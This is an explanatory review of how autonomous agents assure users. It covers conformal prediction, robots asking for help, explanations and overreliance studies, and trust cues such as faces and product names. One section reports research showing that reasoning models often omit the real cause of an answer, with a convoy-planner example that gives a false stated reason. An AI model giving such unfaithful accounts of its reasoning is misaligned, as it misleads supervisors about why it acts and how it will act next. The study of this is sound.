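1. The designer chooses a score for how badly a prediction missed. Here it is the number of minutes by which a mission overran.
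2. She collects 99 missions that played no part in building the planner and calculates the score for each. These are the calibration cases, so called because they set the threshold.
3. She sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Say that the 90th smallest overrun is 6 minutes.
4. For a new mission, the software adds this threshold to the prediction. If the planner predicts 40 minutes, the stated limit is 46.

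Adding the new mission's overrun to the other 99 gives 100 scores. If the new mission arises in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the threshold.

This argument works even if the planner's model of the roads or the pursuer is wrong. Poor predictions might raise the threshold from 6 minutes to 25, which would make the guarantee much less useful but still valid. The argument does require the new mission to be like the calibration missions. If the pursuer changes tactics after the designer has collected those missions, the guarantee no longer holds, and the calculation won't reveal this.

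The 10 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 missions she might have collected. For the set she has, the true error rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 10. A larger set reduces this variation.

The same method can estimate both how long a mission will take and how well it will go. Israelsen and colleagues cite Guyer and Dietterich, who used conformal prediction to estimate the probability that a planning agent's total reward will fall within a range the user chooses.

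### Robots that ask when several actions remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult its user. The system, KnowNo, works with a language model that plans the robot's actions. In one example, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

The language model first proposes several possible actions, and the software adds the option that none of them is right. The model then gives each option a probability. To set the threshold, the researchers use past instructions for which they know the right action. Each instruction's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. With 99 such instructions and a permitted error of 10 per cent, they would again take the 90th smallest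 score as the threshold.

If that score is 0.75, KnowNo keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25 for a new instruction. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.45 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks which the user meant. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 0.9, only that action would remain and the robot would go ahead. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

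The set of remaining actions contains the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. If the user always answers correctly, the robot therefore chooses the right action at least that often. Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out that action and that the text given to the language model describes the scene fully, so it does not apply if the robot drops the plastic bowl or its camera misses the metal one.

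Later systems have mostly tried to ask fewer unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024), by Liang, Zhang and Fisac, gives the language model examples of reasoning about earlier ambiguous instructions, which helps it distinguish ambiguity in an instruction from its own uncertainty. Mullen and Manocha (2024) combine the model's probabilities with an estimate of whether each action is possible in the scene, so the robot doesn't ask about a bowl that isn't there. Both keep a conformal threshold, as does the multi-robot planner described earlier.

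When a robot using KnowNo acts without asking for help, its silence is a better-founded assurance than the assembly robot's was, but a weaker one than a user might think. Suppose a robot receives 100 instructions, asks about 50 and gets all of those right with the user's help. It acts on the other 50 without asking and chooses wrongly on 10. It is right on 90 per cent of all the instructions, as promised, but wrong on 20 per cent of those it acts on without asking.

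### What an average guarantee leaves open

The same problem arises with any condition that affects success. Suppose nine convoy missions in ten take place by day and the tenth by night. The vehicle succeeds on 95 per cent of day missions and 45 per cent of night missions, so its overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

The guarantee that at most 10 per cent of missions will fail is true on average across all missions, but a supervisor who relies on it at night will lose more than half her convoys. The average might help someone plan for the whole fleet, but anyone deciding about tonight's mission needs the failure rate for night missions.

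Designers can set separate thresholds for day and night, but each group then needs enough calibration cases. In the travel-time example, only about ten of the 99 missions would be at night. With ten cases and a permitted error of 10 per cent, the rule sets the threshold at the largest of the ten scores. The limit for night missions would therefore depend entirely on the worst one so far, and could be too loose to be useful. Separate thresholds also protect only against differences that someone thought to look for, so thresholds for day and night won't reveal that the vehicle's real weakness is wet gravel.

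A confidence report, by contrast, can apply to a single mission. The planner can simulate tonight's mission and give a figure for this road network in the dark, but the figure depends on the planner's model being right. The designer could use conformal prediction to check the planner's forecasts against past missions, but the result would again be an average.

### Controllers built from a specification

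Another approach avoids probabilities by building the controller, the software that chooses the vehicle's actions, directly from the user's requirements. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2013), by Raman, Lignos and colleagues, describes a system that translates ordinary English instructions for a robot into *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must always be true and what must eventually happen. The system then searches for a controller that meets every requirement, whatever the surroundings do within stated assumptions. If one exists, the system builds it, and the controller is correct by construction. Otherwise, the system tells the user which requirements cause the problem.

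Suppose the convoy supervisor enters "always stay off the bridge" and "eventually reach the north exit", and the bridge is the only way north. No route can satisfy both, so the system would identify these two instructions as the conflict. She could then drop one of them or choose another exit. A planner that reported only a zero chance of success would also warn her that the plan can't work, but it wouldn't show her what to change.

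A subtler conflict arises if the supervisor enters "never be on the same road as the pursuer" and "eventually reach the north exit". Both can be met if the pursuer stays away, but if the assumptions allow him to park on the last road before the exit, no controller can guarantee both. The system then has to refuse, even if he would hardly ever park there. She could get a controller by adding the assumption that he never stays on that road for long, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as her knowledge of the pursuer.

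Israelsen and colleagues value the definite yes-or-no answers that such methods provide, but list several obstacles. Users find it hard to translate what they want into precise logic, so a controller can meet its specification and still not do what they intended. Accepting ordinary English makes this easier, but misunderstandings are still possible. The calculations also grow quickly with the size of the problem, especially when chance plays a large part, as it does for the doughnut truck and the convoy.

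Designers often respond by relaxing the requirement, for example from "never meet the pursuer" to "meet him with a probability of at most 10 per cent". This lets the software accept missions it would otherwise have to reject, but it must now calculate the probability from a model of how the pursuer moves. If he has started waiting in ambush, the guarantee will be wrong for the same reason as the simulated escape probability.

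## What does an explanation assure a user of?

A chance of escape gives the supervisor a number but no reason for it. If the vehicle turns off the direct road, she will probably want to know why. Designers can meet this need with an after-the-fact explanation, an account of a decision that the agent or some separate software produces once the agent has made it. (A readable decision tree doesn't need one, because the user can follow the model itself.)

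### How, why and whether

An explanation can cover how the agent works, why it chose a particular action, or whether it can do the task. "The planner estimates where the pursuer is and picks the route with the best average score" explains how the agent works, and is true whether the resulting plan is good or bad. "A sensor picked up movement on the direct road, so the planner chose the detour" explains why the agent chose that route. "About 85 of 100 missions like this one would succeed" is about whether the agent can do the task, and is the same thing as a confidence report.

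A clear and correct answer to the second question can leave the third unanswered. Suppose the planner estimates a 10 per cent chance of escape by the direct road and 20 per cent by the detour. The sensor report is the true reason for the turn, and the detour is the better road, but a supervisor who approved such plans would lose four convoys in five. She might approve them more readily because the reason makes sense. If autonomy is a form of delegation, as Israelsen and Ahmed hold, she most needs to know about the system's ability.

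A reason is still useful when she can check it. If a technician has told her that the sensor on the direct road has been raising false alarms all morning, she can see that the planner turned for a bad reason. The escape probability alone wouldn't have shown her this.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") is a popular way to explain a single decision by almost any model without looking inside it. Suppose two sensors near the direct road have raised an alarm, and the planner rates the chance of escape 30 percentage points higher by the detour than by the direct road.

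1. The software creates variations of the input, here by leaving out one or both alarms. With many inputs, it would try a random sample of variations.
2. It runs the planner on each variation and records the detour's lead over the direct road, f.
3. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the real input.
4. It fits a simple model, g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where each z is 1 if that alarm is present and 0 if it isn't. The fitted values of w make the weighted sum of (f − g)² as small as possible.
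5. It shows the user which inputs have the largest values of w.

| Alarms in the input | Weight | Detour's lead according to the planner | Detour's lead according to the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the real case) | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| Only one (two variations) | 0.5 each | 25 | 18 |
| Neither | 0.25 | −10 | 3 |

Here w₁ and w₂ are both 15, so the supervisor reads that each alarm added 15 points to the detour's lead. If one alarm turned out to be false, the lead would fall only from 30 to 25, because either alarm alone produces most of it, but she might conclude from the explanation that it would halve. If both were false, the planner would take the direct road, although the simple model still puts the detour ahead. The explanation also depends on how the designer weighted the four cases, which she never sees. With equal weights, each alarm would have counted for 20 points.

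Even an explanation that fit perfectly would describe only this decision. It would not show whether the alarms were genuine or whether the vehicle can cope with the detour.

### Why the detour and not the bridge

The supervisor may ask why the vehicle is taking the detour rather than the bridge. A *contrastive explanation* answers by comparing the two routes. One way to produce it is to add her alternative as a requirement ("the route must cross the bridge"), let the planner find the best plan that meets it, and compare that plan with the original. The answer might be that the bridge would save 20 minutes, but the pursuer catches the convoy in 15 of 100 simulated runs on the detour and in 40 of 100 on the bridge route, mostly on the bridge itself, where the vehicle can't turn off.

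This is short and addresses what puzzled her, but it leaves out whatever the two plans have in common. Both figures come from the same model of the pursuer, so a mistake in that model affects both. The comparison also omits any third route she didn't think to ask about.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested contrastive explanations for agents that choose actions from stored beliefs, goals and plans. People did not consistently prefer them to full explanations, but they trusted the agent more after receiving them. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation at all, perhaps because they were too long or complex. The agent was trustworthy, so more trust was an improvement, but the result doesn't show that a contrastive explanation would lower trust in an untrustworthy agent. The study also suggests that an explanation may not match what the user wanted to know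 if the software contrasts the action with an alternative she never considered likely.

### Explanations without content

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library copier to let her go first. For a small job, 60 per cent agreed when she gave no reason and 94 per cent when she said she was in a rush. When she said she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first, 93 per cent agreed.

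Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" ones, which had the form of a reason but added no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which described the calculation and how certain the system was.

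| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With such small groups, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as four to none about 9 per cent of the time. The difference in reported trust is more striking. However, the empty explanation also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than the empty reason.

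Bad explanations do not always increase trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and those given plausible but bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those given none. Empty explanations may have a different effect because they contain nothing to disagree with, whereas people can see when an explanation highlights the wrong part of a picture, or disagree with a claim about a song.

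A larger experiment measured satisfaction and usefulness separately. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age for hypothetical people to claim a state pension, and then tested them without help. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. Another read useful ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. On the test, people were wrong by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 2.9 years after none and 3.1 years after empty ones. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, so a satisfaction survey alone could not have shown a designer which explanations were useful.

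### When explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

The largest of these experiments, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the logic questions, so that blindly following it would gain people little. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME selected the words to highlight in some versions, and a human expert selected the text in others.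 The explanations for the logic questions were all expert-written.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw LIME's highlights for that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on any task, even when an expert wrote them. An explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less.

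Such a cancellation can do net harm if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an explanation leads the convoy supervisor to approve two more good plans and two more bad ones. She makes the same number of right decisions, but with the penalties assumed earlier, 10 for a failed mission and 1 for a missed success, she gains 2 and loses 20.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and both its answer and the runner-up when its confidence was low. As intended, people became less inclined to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but they still had to identify the right answer, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

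Better understanding doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a paper in the field of explainable AI (XAI), found that explanation interfaces increased people's understanding and trust, and that these increases could partly account for greater overreliance.

### When explanations make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. On this account, many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. An explanation should help if it makes checking much easier.

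They tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting made no clear difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or on medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, highlighting reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

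The format also mattered. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right…") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze step by step. In a small follow-up, the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, 114 people relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The theory predicts this, because if the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that catches every error is worth at most 10 cents in the first case and a fifth of a cent in the second.

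These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall both explains the AI's answer and proves it correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The convoy supervisor could similarly check that a highlighted route reaches the exit and avoids closed roads, but she could not check where the pursuer is, which accounts for most of the risk.

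### What the reviews find

Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that the average benefit of explanations is small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 articles on classification tasks. People given an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance only a little. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the average may be an overestimate.

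Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combine 90 studies and find a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability would therefore account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The correlation does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises earlier experiments as showing that explanations make people follow advice more without helping them tell right advice from wrong, which is close to Bansal and colleagues' view.

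Feedback may change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. When they also learned the answers, it did 0.3 better, though the uncertainty range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

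The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment. Comparing separate experiments can mislead, as Bansal and colleagues' work shows. Their participants learned the right answer after every example, and those given explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people on the beer reviews. This fits Berger and colleagues' pattern, but participants who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well, so the explanations were not the cause.

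A designer therefore can't assume that explanations will improve a supervisor's decisions. Explanations are most promising when she can check them with little effort. Simulated missions could give her feedback even on the plans she rejects.

One experiment suggests that the content of an explanation also matters. Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Integrity-Based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, had 160 people estimate the calories in meals with an AI agent's help. The explanations expressed the agent's integrity through honesty about its capability, transparency about how it decided, or openness about possible biases in its data or algorithm. The agent that was open about possible biases earned appropriate trust more often than the others, while honesty about capability was better at building and restoring the trust that people reported. Openness about bias may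 have worked through one of Israelsen and Ahmed's three targets, although integrity itself is not among them. If the convoy planner discloses that it learned mostly from missions in dry weather, the supervisor learns something about its integrity and also that she should be careful when it rains.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is *faithful* if the reason it gives is what produced the decision. It can be plausible without being faithful. LIME derives its explanations from the model's outputs, so they are tied to its behaviour, but they are still approximations. In the earlier example, the simple model wrongly implied that the planner would take the detour even without the alarms.

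The problem is worse with language models because they can write a fluent reason for almost anything. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls these accounts "exoplanations": they look like explanations but might not describe how the model reached its answer. The paper warns that exoplanations can give users false confidence in invented statements, and it considers presenting them as real explanations in an interface a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users.

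Fluent explanations may be most harmful when an agent is outside the conditions it was built for. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn the numerical explanations of an energy forecast into clear prose. Other language models, and sometimes the same ones, then judged the forecasts with or without this prose. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and it made the judges worse at spotting unreliable forecasts when the inputs were unlike the forecaster's training data. The judges were not people, so this is only suggestive for a human supervisor. But an explanation that makes a strange situation sound normal would distort her sense of situational normality, the part of trust she most needs to get right in such a case.

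Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems more likely to be faithful, since it can influence the answer, but earlier work by Turpin, cited by Atf and Lewis, found that it can misrepresent why a model gave its answer. Researchers can test for faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

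Suppose a language model plans the convoy's route, and its instructions include a remark that the commander likes the bridge. The model chooses the bridge because of the remark, but writes that the bridge has the best view of the surrounding roads. The supervisor confirms that the view is the best and approves the plan. She now has a true belief about the bridge but wrongly believes that the model chose it for the view. Next time, she will expect the model to choose the road with the best view, but it may choose whichever road the commander has praised.

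How much this matters depends on what the supervisor uses the explanation for. In the maze experiments, people could check the AI's answer without knowing whether its explanation was faithful, because any path that avoided every wall was right. Likewise, if the supervisor can fully check a plan from the reasons given, she doesn't need to know whether the planner actually used them. That becomes important when she wants to predict what the planner will do on the next mission, or to judge whether she can approve its plans without checking them.

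## What do users infer from a machine's looks and behaviour?

Israelsen and Ahmed hold that users always form some kind of trust relationship with an agent. Without designed assurances, they rely on implicit ones. A supervisor who receives no explanation or confidence report from a vehicle's planner still judges it by how the vehicle looks and drives, and perhaps by her colleagues' complaints. If a system doesn't report its uncertainty, users may even assume it is perfectly confident.

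People can feel fairly sure about what a machine will do with almost no evidence. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in everyday situations such as passing a pedestrian. Each person watched ten clips and predicted the robot's next action from six options. When the robot gave no signal, people were right about 14 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 7.

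How people respond to a machine can depend on whether they are alone or in a group. The Harvard engineering school's article *automaton we trust* describes an experiment in which Serena Booth had a robot ask people to let it into a student residence. People on their own did so in 19 per cent of trials, and groups did in 71 per cent. The robot was the same each time, so its design can't explain the difference.

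Judging by appearances is often reasonable. Suppose the convoy supervisor thinks a vehicle has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a mission without breaking down, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 40 per cent of the vehicles that break down have rust holes, and only 20 per cent of the others do, then by Bayes' rule

odds after seeing rust = 4 × (0.20 / 0.40) = 2

so the chance falls to 67 per cent. But if rust is just as common on vehicles with good planners as on vehicles with bad ones, the corresponding ratio for the planner is 1, and her opinion of the planner shouldn't change. She makes a mistake if she sees the rust and rejects a good route because of it.

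### Mistakes that users can see

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) used a guide robot and a staged fire to test whether a machine's mistakes count heavily against it. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It led some volunteers into the wrong room first and drove round in a circle twice. For several others it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

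Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs, was in the other direction. The researchers expected that people who had seen the robot fail earlier would ignore it, but everyone followed it, however badly it had done before. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

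It is hard to know how much of this was trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. The researchers also suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Because everyone followed the robot whether or not it had made mistakes earlier, the experiment couldn't show whether some volunteers trusted it less but followed it anyway. In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes.

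Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, measured opinions as well as actions. Forty people met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice on a plant, which 27 of them did. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The type of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

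Israelsen suggests that institution-based trust explains this result, because people may have thought the robot was incompetent but its designers must have known what they were doing. That is plausible, though the participants also had reason to trust the experimenters, who were unlikely to let a robot do serious damage. Similarly, if a convoy supervisor's organisation has issued the planner and expects her to use it, she might keep approving its plans long after she has stopped believing in them.

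Repeated mistakes seem harder to overlook. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* reports an experiment at the University of Michigan in which 240 people each worked alongside a robot that made mistakes at set points. The robot tried to win back their trust with explanations, apologies, denials or promises, but none of these worked after three mistakes.

Users' trust depends on the pattern of a machine's mistakes as well as their number. Israelsen describes an experiment by Freedy and colleagues in which people supervised an unmanned ground vehicle of low, medium or high ability. They learned to trust even the low-ability vehicle as long as it behaved consistently. Muir and Moray found a similar result with a simulated pasteurising plant, although Israelsen notes that part of their analysis relied on only six people. This makes sense if trust includes predictability as well as competence. For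 example, a supervisor can work with a planner that always fails on networks with bridges, because she knows when to overrule it.

Freedy and colleagues also found that people were more likely to use the medium-ability vehicle if they had started with the high-ability one rather than the low-ability one. The same behaviour can therefore affect two supervisors differently, depending on what each used before.

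Mistakes can even make a robot more appealing. In *To Err is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues programmed faults into a social robot. People liked it significantly more than a flawless one, according to the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017). But someone who likes a faulty robot might still not rely on it to lead a convoy.

In these experiments, the researchers planned the robots' mistakes. When a software fault makes a robot drive in circles, its engineer did not plan it, but people watching see the same behaviour. An experiment can therefore show how a feature affects trust, but not whether the maker of a similar robot intended that feature.

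### Human-like looks and voices

Many designers give robots faces, limbs or voices because they assume that people get on better with human-like machines. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. It found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, mostly on how people perceived the robots, but it found no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

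According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people respond better to robots as the robots become more human-like, until a very close resemblance puts people off. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* combined 49 studies with 3,556 participants, but too few of the studies used very human-like robots to show whether a very close resemblance does have this effect.

Small details of a face can affect trust. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, tested whether people trust robots with baby-like features. They used Furhat, a robot head with a digital face projected onto a mask, and gave it eight faces that combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thin or thick eyebrows. Thirty-two people rated each face on statements such as "I can trust the robot". They also played a money game with each one, choosing how many tokens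 to hand over. The tokens would multiply in value, and the robot would decide how many to give back.

The four faces with round eyes averaged 4.3 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and the four with narrow eyes averaged 3.7. People also risked more tokens on the round-eyed faces. Eye size made no difference overall, perhaps because some people found the large eyes "alien". The most trusted face, with small round eyes and thin eyebrows, scored 4.55, and the least trusted, with small narrow eyes and thick eyebrows, scored 3.33.

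This trust was clearly unwarranted, because the shape of the eyes had no bearing on how the robot would play. Looks should have the most influence in a case like this, because the participants never found out how many tokens a robot returned and had only its face to judge by. A supervisor who has watched fifty missions has much better evidence and may be less influenced by the vehicle's appearance.

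A robot's face and voice can also change with events. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before the first task, participants rated their trust at 65.3 out of 100 on average.

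| Average trust | After success and glad face | After failure | After sad face and apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

In the delivery task, trust fell by 19.5 points and then regained 8.6, or 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, it regained 38 per cent of the loss. However, every participant saw the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. Likewise, the glad face always came with a success, which would probably have raised trust anyway.

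An apology is also weak evidence that a robot will do better next time. If a planner apologised after losing a convoy, the supervisor would be right to think it no more able than before. The participants seem to have partly recognised this. After the apology in the delivery task, their ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, but those of its competence and consistency rose only to the low 60s. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, the apology in that task lowered trust further.

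Human-like behaviour can also reduce trust. Israelsen describes a game by Wu and colleagues in which players risked coins by entrusting them to an opponent. The opponent was always an AI, but only some players knew this, and the others believed it was a person. To make it seem human, the researchers added random delays before its moves. Players trusted the AI more than the supposed human. Wu and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as more predictable and free of feelings, and Israelsen thinks the AI's steady timing also played a part. If so, designers should pay attention to delays. For example, if a convoy planner takes longer than usual because another program is using the processor, its supervisor may think it is struggling with the route.

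In an experiment that Israelsen also covers, Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to cooperate with a robot in the same room than with one on a screen. They attribute this to greater trust, but people may simply find it harder to refuse a robot standing in front of them.

These studies are difficult to compare because they measure different things, including ratings, tokens and cooperation. Even the rating questions vary. Of the 34 articles that de Souza and colleagues reviewed, nine measured trust with questions the researchers had written for their own study. One experiment may find that a face increases trust and another that it doesn't, partly because they measured different kinds of trust.

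### The length and tone of an answer

People can judge a chatbot by how it writes. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Their *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's internal confidence. Their *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

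If a model's internal confidence averages 60 per cent over a set of answers and readers' confidence averages 75 per cent, the calibration gap is 15 points. If the model then gives the same answers at twice the length, and readers' confidence rises to 80 per cent while the model's stays at 60, the gap grows to 20 points. The discrimination gap would grow if the extra text made the wrong answers sound as convincing as the right ones.

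Length is reasonable evidence of knowledge when the writer is a person. A colleague who can write two detailed pages about a road network has probably studied it, because doing so would be difficult otherwise. A language model can write two pages on almost anything with little effort, so the length is much weaker evidence. A company can also make users overconfident without intending to. If it trains a model on people's ratings, and the raters prefer longer answers, the model will learn to write at length whether or not this misleads users about how much it knows.

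Tone works in a similar way, but designers can make it useful. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. The model's usual tone was an implicit assurance that had misled readers about its accuracy. The new wording made the assurance explicit and gave readers useful information about each answer.

### Product names

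A system's name can influence people before they have used it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers, who were told the names of five driver-assistance systems but not their makers. Of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other names. Yet one of those other systems, General Motors' Super Cruise, was designed for hands-free driving on certain motorways, while Autopilot was not.

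The survey measured opinions, and drivers may behave differently once they own the car and have read its warnings. But regulators have treated such names as a problem in themselves. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars there. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is contradictory about whether the car needs a driver.

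### When signals conflict

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the robot Spot compared body leans and gestures, flashing lights, displayed text and speech as signals. Spot's path stayed the same within each situation, so any difference came from the signals.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | About 44% | 4.2 |
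| Lights | About 58% | Not clearly different from no signal |
| Speech | About 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text | About 88% | Above 5.5 |

Body movement made people about three times as accurate as no signal, but slightly less confident. People who saw the movements may have noticed that they were ambiguous, whereas people who saw no signal had nothing to make them doubt their guess. Text and speech worked well partly because they stated the answer, such as "turning left". The researchers had also made the display large and easy to see in the videos. Words might work much less well on a noisy street or from behind the robot. Adding a matching signal to an explicit one did not make people more accurate.

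In the conflicting clips, two signals pointed to different actions, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Cohen and colleagues expected this to damage people's confidence and trust. Confidence was lower than when signals agreed, especially when the body contradicted the text, lights or speech, but no lower than when the robot gave no signal. Trust fell only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant for any of the signals.

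This result is worrying if it holds outside online videos. A robot that announces one turn and begins another may have a fault, so people should trust it less until they know which signal is right. Average ratings also don't show whether people believed the text or the robot's body. Designers need to know this because it affects which side of the robot people will step to.

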